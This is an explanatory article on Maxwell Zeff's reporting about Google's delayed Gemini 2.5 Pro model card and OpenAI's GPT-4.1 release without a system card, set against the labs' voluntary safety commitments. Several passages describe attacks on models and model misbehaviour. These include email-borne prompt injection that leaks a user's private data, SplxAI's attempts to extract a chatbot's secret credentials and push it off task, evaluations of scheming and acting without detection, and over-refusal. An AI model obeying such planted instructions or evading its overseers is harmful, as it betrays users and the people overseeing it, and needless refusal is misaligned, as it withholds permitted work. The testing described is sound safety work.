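# Maxwell Zeff's reporting on AI labs' missing and delayed safety reports

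## What safety reports are and what the labs had promised by 2025

Maxwell Zeff is a technology reporter who covers the business of artificial intelligence. He wrote about AI for the technology site Gizmodo until July 2024, when TechCrunch hired him as a senior writer (Chris Roush, *TechCrunch hires Zeff as a senior writer*, 2024). WIRED hired him in November 2025. In the memo announcing the hire, WIRED's executive editor, Brian Barrett, praised Zeff's run of scoops on the industry (Roush, *Wired hires features editor, AI reporter*, 2025).

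In April 2025, while at TechCrunch, Zeff wrote about two missing safety documents. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card. The research tools used here could not access either TechCrunch article, so this account is based on the labs' own documents, other outlets' reporting and published commentary. Findings are attributed to Zeff only where an open source credits him, and his two stories are identified by subject because none of the open sources found gives their headlines.

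A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to describe its intended uses, limits, performance and safety testing. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a similar, usually longer document called a system card, which also covers the safeguards around the model. Here, "safety report" means either document, or any other technical report that gives safety test results. Legal duties to publish such reports came later, so in April 2025 Google and OpenAI were bound mainly by their own promises.

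### From model cards to system cards

The idea came largely from inside Google. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. Eight of the nine authors gave Google addresses, and they presented the paper at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. They complained that people discovered a model's flaws only after it was in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found, for example, that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her own face. The documentation that came with machine learning models gave users very little information.

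The proposed card had nine parts: basic details of the model, its intended use, factors that might affect its performance, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. The most important part was the results, which developers were supposed to break down by group. In the sample card for a smile detector, the model was wrong far more often when it labelled older men as smiling than when it labelled people in other groups as smiling. A single accuracy figure would have hidden that difference.

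A second sample card, for a classifier of toxic comments, compared two versions of the same model. The first did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better. Mitchell and colleagues concluded from this that developers should update the card with each new release, and that teams might catch such faults sooner if cards were a standard part of launches. They acknowledged that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that cards could soon be standardised well enough to rule out misleading ones, so they also wanted third-party audits.

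A general-purpose chatbot fits this template badly. It has no single task on which to compare error rates, and how people might use it is as much a concern as whom it might fail. In March 2023 OpenAI appended a system card to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that addressed both problems. The company described hazards from the model's limits, such as convincing but false text, and from its abilities, such as better advice on illicit acts. It also described its preparations for release, including changes to the model, monitoring of users and work with outside experts. It conceded that these protections "remain brittle in some cases".

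System cards gave prominence to two kinds of testing. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found plenty of both in OpenAI's 2025 documentation for GPT-5, including red-teaming by several outside organisations. Such coverage is far from typical. Across 100 model cards, the paper found the technical categories in more than 90%, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

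### What an outsider can check

The description of the model and its intended uses is the least technical part of a safety report. A customer can check whether the developer advises against the use they have planned, and a journalist can compare the stated limits with the advertising. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, and found that training data and computing power were among the topics they disclosed least about.

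Capability scores are easier to verify, since anyone with access to the model can rerun a public benchmark. But a model may have seen the test questions in training, which inflates its score. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

Dangerous-capability results matter most and are the hardest to check. Outsiders normally get the finished product with its safeguards on, so they cannot repeat tests the lab ran without safeguards and must rely on the lab's description. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, lists common gaps in these descriptions. Some developers write that a model scored above the human average without saying which humans, or give no human comparison at all. Others report results only for the model with safeguards, which makes it look less dangerous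 than it would be if someone got around them. A careful reader can spot these omissions and judge whether the lab's conclusion follows from its evidence, but still has to trust the lab's numbers.

Claims about red-teaming are easier to check when a report names the people who did it. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists OpenAI's outside red-teamers by name, so a reporter could at least ask them how much time and access they had. Claims about safeguards are easier to check than those about red-teaming, because any user can try to break the safeguards on the day of release.

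The last thing to look for in a safety report is the decision to release the model. Several labs publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. Outsiders need the safety report to compare the test results with the threshold and see whether the company followed its framework, or applied it to that model at all.

Even a full report falls well short of an audit. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose evaluations of risk but often give too little detail for others to reproduce them, and that only some let third parties test a model before release. The companies' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the team had rewritten its indicators and added companies in between, which may explain some of the drop. Still, in a report a company makes specific claims under its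 own name that later evidence can contradict.

### Three promises to publish

The first promise dates from July 2023, when the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the sixth, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations, the limitations that affect appropriate use, the model's effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial tests of whether it is fit to deploy. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the full text, including the scope clause.

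Eight more companies joined the commitments in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. The promise had not lapsed by April 2025. The companies had said they intended it to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the commitments.

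The second text is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, from October 2023. In the third of its eleven actions, the seven governments called on developers to publish "transparency reports containing meaningful information for all new significant releases" and keep them up to date. The suggested contents closely follow the White House list and add risks to human rights.

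The charge of a broken promise is weaker under the G7 code than under the other two texts. The code has no list of signatories, and Wang and colleagues observe that companies have not signed on to it as they did with some national commitments. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in the *Fortune* article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, nonetheless counted Google among the companies that committed to comply. Some companies have endorsed the code, including Inflection AI, which declared its support in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*. In February 2025 thirteen companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, pledged to complete a reporting questionnaire based on the code, according to the OECD (2025), the intergovernmental body that runs the questionnaire. The first 19 submissions, which the OECD announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*, describe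 each developer's practices in general, so they do not replace a report on a particular model.

The third promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

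The Seoul text, archived in full as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), mentions reporting in two places. In the preamble, the companies affirm a list of existing good practices, including public reporting of a model or system's capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. In point VII, the only one of the two passages with exceptions, they promise "public transparency" on how they assess risks, set thresholds and apply safeguards.

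| Promise | Models covered | When a report is due | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" | With "public releases"; no date | Dangerous-capability results that it would not be responsible to publish |
| White House, September 2023 | Generative models more powerful than the company's own best | As in July | As in July |
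| G7 code, October 2023 | "The most advanced AI systems", not defined further | With "new significant releases"; no date | None specific to reports; the whole code is voluntary guidance |
| Seoul, May 2024 | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones | No date for reports on models; safety frameworks due by the February 2025 summit in Paris | Details that would increase risk, or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit; companies should still share these with trusted parties such as their home government |

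### Which models count

The word "current" in the July 2023 scope clause can be read two ways. It may refer to the day of signing, in which case the clause covers models more capable than GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, all of which it names. A great many later models meet that standard. Or it may refer to the day of each new release, as Nolan and Kahn read it, in which case the clause covers only a model that beats everything already on the market. Oddly, a lab that launched the second-best model in the world would then owe the public no report, and whether a lab owed one could depend on what a rival had released the week before.

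Within days, Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, pointed out that the clause left out every model no more capable than GPT-4 (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, CNAS, 2023). The signatories also named no test for "overall more powerful", which makes the clause hard to apply when one model leads in coding and another in reading images. Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter, argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was plainly in scope because Google's own announcement called it state-of-the-art on many benchmarks.

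The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September document for the second round of signatories, uses a different standard from July's. It covers any model more powerful than the best its own maker has produced. This includes models from a company well behind the leaders if they surpass its previous best, but excludes any cheaper or faster model less powerful than its maker's flagship, however capable. It is unclear whether this wording also replaced the July clause for Google and OpenAI. The Seoul definition is broader than the July clause if that clause's threshold is read as rising over time, because a model only has to match the most advanced ones. The later dispute over GPT-4.1 depended on which models the commitments cover.

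Fist had asked for ways for companies to prove that they had kept their word, but Wang and colleagues found that the White House never set up any monitoring. They graded 16 companies on what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. OpenAI and Google, the two labs that Zeff wrote about a few months later, came first with 83.3% and third with 76.7%. The mean for all 16 was 53.3%.

### When a model counts as released

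AI companies often launch a model in stages. A preview gives the public early access to a version labelled as unfinished, while general availability means full release as a supported product. None of the three texts distinguishes between these stages or defines "release".

The ordinary meaning of the words favours the earlier date. If anyone can sign up and use a model, the company has released it to the public, and labelling it a "preview" does not stop people from misusing it. The reports must also cover tests of fitness for deployment, which have to come before deployment, so the lab should have results to publish on launch day. The White House text also puts the publication of test results in the same passage as the duty to ensure that products are safe before the public gets them.

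A company could argue that a preview is a kind of test and that the report belongs with the finished product, and the wording of the commitments leaves room for that. In Seoul, the signatories agreed to assess risks before deploying a model but set no deadline for publishing the results. A lab can therefore finish its tests before launch and publish the results months later without missing a written deadline. OpenAI had already done something similar in early 2025 with Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. Nolan and Kahn reported that OpenAI published the system card weeks after it first released the tool.

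## Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro before its model card, March to August 2025

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. In the launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2025), called the model state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks. It debuted in first place on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers people prefer. Developers could try it the same day in Google AI Studio, and paying subscribers could select it in the Gemini app. Google labelled this version "experimental" and published no safety report with it.

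That week Transformer called the launch one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that the word "safety" did not appear in Google's announcement. Besides the broken promise, the newsletter was worried about biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build them, and if Gemini was better than those models, it might carry more of that risk. Without a card, nobody outside Google could tell whether it did, or even whether the company had run the tests. Google DeepMind had not replied to Transformer's request for comment by publication.

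Google gave its first explanations the following week. On 2 April a spokesperson told *Fortune* that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". TechCrunch published Zeff's story on 3 April. According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because the release was experimental. She said that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card at the full launch, after collecting feedback from a limited release and improving the model. But TIME reported that days earlier Google had opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

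By 9 April Google had still not published the card, and Nolan and Kahn reported the spokesperson's statement in full. Google said it had carried out "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release. Assurance evaluations are tests by Google staff outside the team that builds the model. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the UK AI Security Institute or the US AI Safety Institute, two government bodies that test models, had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK institute.

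Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, which said it had tested the model first, but it works better as a point about who reviews the tests. Passengers don't need to read a plane's test reports because a regulator has done so. Nobody in the United States had that job for Gemini, so the public report mattered more.

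### The card of 16 April

Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after launch. *Fortune* counted six pages and TIME eight; the file has a cover and seven numbered pages, the last nearly empty. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has a little over two pages on ethics and safety. Google listed red-teaming by human specialists and automated systems, and dangerous-capability evaluations under its safety framework, but gave no results for either. It did not mention outside testers. It said a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

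The card contained five safety figures, all from automated tests and all relative to an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the share of text answers that broke Google's content rules fell by 3.6 percentage points. Google did not give the starting rate, so readers could not tell how often the new model broke the rules. The main safety limitations Google admitted were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy" when it did.

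Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this documentation "meager" and saw it as a sign of a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that he offered two possible explanations for the missing results. Google might not have finished its safety testing before the release, and might still not have finished it, or it might have finished and adopted a new policy of withholding results until it had released the model to all its users.

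Google's later documents give the first explanation some support, at least for dangerous-capability evaluations. The spokesperson had not listed these among the tests done before release. The April card did list them among activities held "prior to release", but the 9 May revision of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) omits those words. In the revision, Google wrote that its evaluations of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach dangerous levels. This suggests that Google launched 2.5 partly on the strength of the older model's results, but it is not proof, because Google did not say when it tested 2.5 itself. The second explanation fits less well, because Google published dangerous-capability results on 28 April, while the model was still a preview. Any policy of waiting for the full release therefore lasted less than two weeks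 after the card appeared.

Bankston also worried that Google might not publish separate results for fine-tuned versions of its models, because the spokesperson had said that it would release a fuller safety report "once per model family". Fine-tuned versions are trained further for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity, and can behave very differently from the original model.

On 6 May, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with better coding skills. Kilpatrick (2025) said in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that Google had brought the release forward by a couple of weeks. Three days after the release, Google revised the model card to cover the new version. But it repeated only some of the cybersecurity evaluations, and for the other dangerous capabilities it relied on the results from the March version.

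### What the later documents added

| Document | Days after launch | Dangerous capabilities | Red-teaming | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card, 16 April | 22 | List of tests, no results | List of methods, no results | No mention |
| Expanded card, 28 April (contents as of 9 May) | 34 | Results in four areas | List of methods, no results | A mention, no names or findings |
| Technical report, 17 June | 84 | Updated results in the same areas | Figures for automated attacks | Summary of findings, no names |

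The expanded card ran to 17 pages and disclosed that the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro the public had been using since March had reached Google's alert threshold for assisting cyberattacks. This was the most important omission from the April card. Google's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards, and sets an alert threshold well below each one. The March version reached none of the critical levels. For cyberattacks, the critical level means cutting the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Google thought that a revision in the next few months might reach that level, and said it had sped up its work on safeguards.

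Google's full technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June on its first page. Doshi (2025) announced the model's general availability the same day in *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, wrote that the longer report came out in late June, months after the full version of the model. Google may have posted the report some days after 17 June, but the gap of months is a mistake unless "full version" means the March launch.

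In the June report, Google again found that the model had reached no critical level. On a newer cybersecurity benchmark, it solved six of the 12 hardest challenges, compared with four in the May card. Google set these challenges at the level of an experienced professional and counted one as solved if any of up to 50 attempts succeeded. In biology and in nuclear and radiological science, the model gave detailed and sometimes potentially actionable answers, but did not reliably get a user past the key obstacles to building a weapon. In AI research, its best attempts scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions. In tests of whether it could deceive its overseers, which Google ran on the March version, the model passed two of five challenges on acting without detection and two of 11 on understanding its own situation.

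The report also includes the red-teaming figures that the April card lacked. Google used other Gemini models to try to provoke the new one into breaking its rules, and recorded a 24.3% violation rate for dangerous content, down from 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a security test, Google hid instructions in an email meant to make the model send a user's private data to an attacker. The most successful of three attack methods worked in 63.8% of 500 trial scenarios, a figure that would have been useful in March to customers who planned to let Gemini read their email.

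In April, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to images broke its content rules less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro's had, by 4.2 points. In June, it reported that they broke the rules more often, by 1.8 points. The reversal shows that readers could learn little from the April figures alone. It does not show that the model became less safe, because Google had changed both the test and the model in between, and its reviewers found no egregious cases.

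Google first described its outside testing in June. It paid several independent groups to examine the model for several weeks, and let them turn off its safety filters and choose their own methods. One group found the model about as capable of scheming against its users as other models it had evaluated. Another had experts in biology, chemistry and logistics play attackers, and judged the model's advice too general to help a real attacker. Google did not name the groups. The groups tested the 6 May preview, which came out 42 days after the launch, but not the final version. Nothing in the report shows that an outsider tested the model before its public release.

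### Beside Claude 4 and Llama 4

Anthropic published a much longer system card for its Claude 4 models in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared several labs' documents that summer and counted 122 pages for Claude 4, including 36 on dangerous capabilities and 29 on whether the model deceives people or pursues hidden goals. Google's card of 16 April had no results on dangerous capabilities, and its expanded card had eight pages on them.

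Page counts are a crude measure, and Anthropic's document covers two models. The institute rated Google's detail on cybersecurity and deception as high, the same as Anthropic's. The documents differed more on biology and chemistry. Anthropic reported more than ten evaluations, including a trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, and red-teaming by experts from the consultancy Deloitte. Google reported three public multiple-choice benchmarks and a set of open questions that experts marked. Anthropic also named an outside tester, Apollo Research.

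Kahn and Nolan thought Google's first card was closer to the one Meta had just published for Llama 4. Meta's card was 14.5 printed pages, about as long as Google's expanded one, but had only one page on dangerous capabilities. Meta wrote that it had tested whether the model helped with weapons and cyberattacks, but gave no numerical results. By the end of April, Google had published much more than Meta on dangerous capabilities.

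### The lawmakers' letter

In an open letter on 29 August, 60 UK lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, which was addressed to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner, as well as members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies' conduct, and that it had chosen Google, whose DeepMind division has its headquarters in London, because the company was close by.

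PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) made three requests:

1. Google should define "deployment" as the point at which the public can use a model.
2. It should publish a timetable for the safety reports on all its future models.
3. It should state, for each release, which government agencies and other outsiders tested the model, and when.

The letter was unfair to Google in one respect: it criticized a minimal card without substantive detail on outside testing, which was true of the April card, but did not mention the expanded card or the June report. The June report had about three pages on outside testing. The letter's third request was still justified, because Google had not yet identified the testers.

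Google then told TIME that the UK AI Security Institute and outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had declined to give *Fortune* this information in April. Google had given the UK institute access only after releasing the model on 25 March.

### Whether Google broke its promises

In April Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate", and in August it said it was fulfilling them. Google's own launch claims meant that the White House promise covered the model on either reading of the July 2023 clause. The April model card does show Claude 3.7 Sonnet ahead on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and GPT-4.5 ahead on SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy. These results might support a weak argument that the promise did not cover the model, since the clause requires a model to be more powerful "overall",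 but Google did not make that argument in any of the replies that *Fortune* and TIME reported.

Google argued that the release was experimental. The argument had some merit, because Google revised the model in May and again in June before the full launch. The lawmakers replied that a model has been deployed in every meaningful sense once anyone on the internet can use it. Google's own documents support them. In a footnote to the May card, Google explained that the "preview" in the April card was the same model as the "experimental" version from March. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) wrote in *Gemini 2.5*, a post for developers on 17 June, that the generally available model had "no changes" from the 5 June preview. Google twice changed the label without changing the model, so these previews ought to count as releases for safety reporting.

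Google's defence is stronger on timing. None of the commitments sets a deadline for the report, so a 22-day delay does not violate their wording. Requiring every report on launch day might also lead safety staff to rush their tests. Still, people need the report when they start using the model, and Google could have announced a delay when it made the promise.

The charge is strongest against the first model card, released in April, which had neither the adversarial test results nor the dangerous-capability results that the White House text calls for. Google could hardly invoke the exception for results that would be irresponsible to publish, because it published its dangerous-capability results 12 days later. The red-teaming results did not appear until June.

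In the Seoul commitments, companies also agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing a model's risks. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* treats Google's silence in April as an explicit breach of this commitment. PauseAI also complained that none of Google's later reports stated whether governments had been involved, which is nearly right. In the June report, Google wrote that it brings in outside groups, "including domain experts and a government body", when a model improves significantly. But its account of the tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned only civil society and commercial organisations, leaving it unclear whether any government had tested this model.

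PauseAI more cautiously accused Google of violating the spirit of another Seoul commitment, to assess risks before deployment. Signatories agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so a company could launch on its internal tests alone. Google therefore did not clearly breach the commitment by giving the UK institute access after launch, but if the institute had found a serious problem, the public would already have been using the model.

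## OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 without a system card, April to May 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 with no system card and no plan to publish one, two days before Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The release also included two smaller, cheaper models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. All three were available only through OpenAI's API, which developers use to build models into their own software, but any developer could use them from the first day. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* promoted them for coding, following instructions and handling long documents. They could take in up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) at once, compared with 128,000 for the older GPT-4o.

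TechCrunch published Zeff's story about the missing system card on 15 April. Two days later, Kahn and Nolan reported OpenAI's explanation that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. OpenAI had released o3 and o4-mini, with a system card, on 16 April, after GPT-4.1 went on sale.

### Behind the frontier, ahead of GPT-4o

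OpenAI could have made the same case without o3 and o4-mini. Its launch post compared GPT-4.1 with models it already sold, and two older reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, were far better at mathematics.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1% | 13.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 90.2% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 91.8% | 86.9% |
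| OpenAI's hard instruction-following test | 49.1% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 51.3% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 54.6% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |

GPT-4.1 came first in only one of these four tests, software engineering. OpenAI left rival labs' models out of its comparison. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI releases, noted that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.9% on MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions through a long conversation. GPT-4.1 scored 38.3%.

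But GPT-4.1 also beat GPT-4o, which had a safety report, in every row. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI had found that GPT-4o posed certain risks, though not enough to hold back its release. Without a report on GPT-4.1, outsiders could not tell whether the more capable model's risks were high enough to justify holding it back.

The explanation looks weaker still given how OpenAI treated GPT-4.5 less than seven weeks earlier. It released that model on 27 February with a system card containing the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", as Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* noted at the time. OpenAI deleted the sentence within hours, for unclear reasons, according to *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025). So in February OpenAI thought that a model could be behind the frontier and still need a card.

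The ratings in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* also suggest that a model behind the frontier is not necessarily low-risk. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 "medium" for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the highest rating at which its rules then allowed a release. In April, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API in July because GPT-4.1 was similar or better on many key capabilities and much cheaper. Customers who switched to GPT-4.1, as OpenAI advised, would be using a model that had no system card.

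Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful models.

### Whether the White House promise covered GPT-4.1

The July 2023 promise applied to new and significant public releases of models beyond the "current industry frontier". GPT-4.1 was new, and OpenAI called it "a significant step forward". The release was public, since any developer could use the model. Whether OpenAI owed a report therefore depends on whether GPT-4.1 was beyond the industry frontier.

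If "current" means July 2023, GPT-4.1 had to beat GPT-4 and its contemporaries to be covered. It almost certainly did, since it outperformed GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4. If "current" means the day of each release, the promise does not cover GPT-4.1, because its lead in software engineering alone did not make it more powerful "overall". The September 2023 version, which compares a model with its maker's previous best, also excludes GPT-4.1, because o1 was stronger on most of OpenAI's own tests. Under the Seoul commitments, a model need only match the most advanced ones to be covered, but GPT-4.1 did so in a few areas at most.

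OpenAI seems to treat "frontier" as a moving standard. When a reporter asked about its policy, a spokesperson pointed to the frontier clause, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. This reading is defensible, and under it OpenAI kept its promise. It also means that OpenAI did more than it had promised when it published a system card for GPT-4.5, and stopped doing so with GPT-4.1 without announcing a change.

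The spokesperson also cited OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which the company had revised on 15 April, the day after it launched GPT-4.1. Goldman and Kahn reported that in the revision OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tests for before release and said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the revised framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

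Google never denied that Gemini 2.5 Pro needed a report, and the dispute was over when to publish it. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need one at all. A deadline in the commitments would have settled Google's case, but settling OpenAI's required a clear definition of which models count as frontier, preferably applied by someone other than the developer.

### The earlier delay over Deep Research

OpenAI had faced a dispute over the timing of a system card two months earlier. On 2 February 2025 it launched Deep Research, its web research tool, for subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. The tool ran on an early version of the then-unreleased o3. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, about twice o3-mini's best score. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said he was sad to see no system card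 or even a brief discussion of red-teaming, given that jump and how close o3-mini already was to dangerous levels of some capabilities.

*We're in Deep Research*, a commentary published soon after the launch, includes a statement that OpenAI gave its author. The company said it had tested the model and rated it medium risk, and would publish a system card when it extended access to the cheaper Plus plan. It did so on 25 February, 23 days after the launch. OpenAI wrote in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) that it had completed "rigorous safety testing" before the Pro launch and had used the time since then to test selected risks further.

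Some of the information in the card could have helped Pro subscribers. For example, one outside red-teamer had used the tool to find the communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. OpenAI also warned that malicious instructions hidden in web pages could make the tool give wrong answers or leak private data. OpenAI's defences stopped nearly all the attacks in its own tests, but the company expected some real attacks to be more advanced.

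The commentary also said that in February OpenAI thought it had to publish safety information once a new model reached Plus, free or API users, but not if it reached only Pro subscribers. By that rule, GPT-4.1 should have had a system card on its first day, because OpenAI released it to every API user. In April, the company instead based the decision on how the model ranked against others.

### Mowshowitz on risk and precedent

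Mowshowitz published his assessment on 16 April. He wrote that he had deliberately left the safety section blank because he could find no mention by OpenAI of any safety concern about GPT-4.1. He thought this was fine in practice, because other available models could already do most of what GPT-4.1 could, so it added very little risk. He also assumed that the people who test models for safety were understandably busy with o3 and o4-mini. He stressed that these were assumptions.

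Mowshowitz then gave two reasons why the risk might be higher than it looked. The first was that a faster or cheaper model can effectively create a new risk, because some harmful uses become practical or profitable only below a certain price. According to OpenAI, GPT-4.1 mini matched or beat GPT-4o on tests of intelligence at 83% lower cost. For a fraudster sending millions of messages, that saving would matter more than a few points on a mathematics benchmark. The second was that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the safeguards on its earlier models worked as well on GPT-4.1.

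His main objection was to the precedent. He wrote that AI labs used to publish a model card and a full account of their precautions whenever they released a model that was plausibly at the frontier, and that they seemed to have stopped. OpenAI had not provided even one sentence saying that it had run its usual tests and found no added risk. This complaint is hard to answer, since writing that sentence would have taken OpenAI almost no effort if it had done the tests.

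### SplxAI's outside test

On 22 April, SplxAI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, published *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025), its own comparison of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. SplxAI says its researchers built a chatbot to advise wealthy clients on financial services. They put a fake administrator login and payment token in its system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a chatbot, and told the chatbot to keep both secret and refuse anything off topic. They then ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios in 11 categories, including data theft, phishing, harmful content and intentional misuse.

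With a system prompt designed for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 failed more often than the older model. SplxAI puts the failure rate at more than double GPT-4o's in its summary and triple in the body of its report. SplxAI then lightly edited the prompt to follow OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1, but the model did worse. It carried out nearly 30% of requests outside its job, such as writing code or answering trivia questions, compared with about 9% for GPT-4o. When SplxAI wrote a new prompt for GPT-4.1 from scratch, the model rejected most of the attacks.

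SplxAI attributes this to GPT-4.1 following instructions more literally than GPT-4o. A business can easily tell a chatbot what to do but can hardly list everything the chatbot should not do, and GPT-4o was better at guessing the unlisted restrictions.

The company profits when businesses worry about this sort of failure, and it keeps its full list of scenarios private, so nobody else can repeat the test. The comparison also favoured GPT-4o, which was tested with a prompt designed for it and never with the final prompt. The results are better evidence of what happens when a business swaps one model for the other than of which model is safer. Many of the failures were harmless in themselves, as when a bank's chatbot converts units for a customer.

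They could still be expensive for a business that didn't expect them. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, told CyberScoop that the final prompt took his team four to five hours. He expected many companies to switch to GPT-4.1 because OpenAI advertised it as a sort of successor to GPT-4o, and he expected the less technical ones to keep their old prompts. SplxAI complained that the launch post did not warn customers about this. That is slightly unfair, because OpenAI said in the post that GPT-4.1 could be more literal and recommended "being explicit and specific in prompts", though it presented this as advice on getting good results, not as a security matter.

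### OpenAI's response in May

OpenAI had planned to keep GPT-4.1 out of ChatGPT, but changed its mind after users asked for it. On 14 May it gave paying subscribers access, and GPT-4.1 mini replaced GPT-4o mini for everyone. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the models had gone through "standard safety evaluations", but the company did not say when.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the company's approach on X the same day. Windows Central's *Am I crazy or is GPT-4.1 the best model for coding?* quotes him as arguing that GPT-4.1 added no new kinds of input or output, added no new ways of interacting with the model, and "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence". He said its safety considerations were therefore "substantial" but different from those of frontier models.

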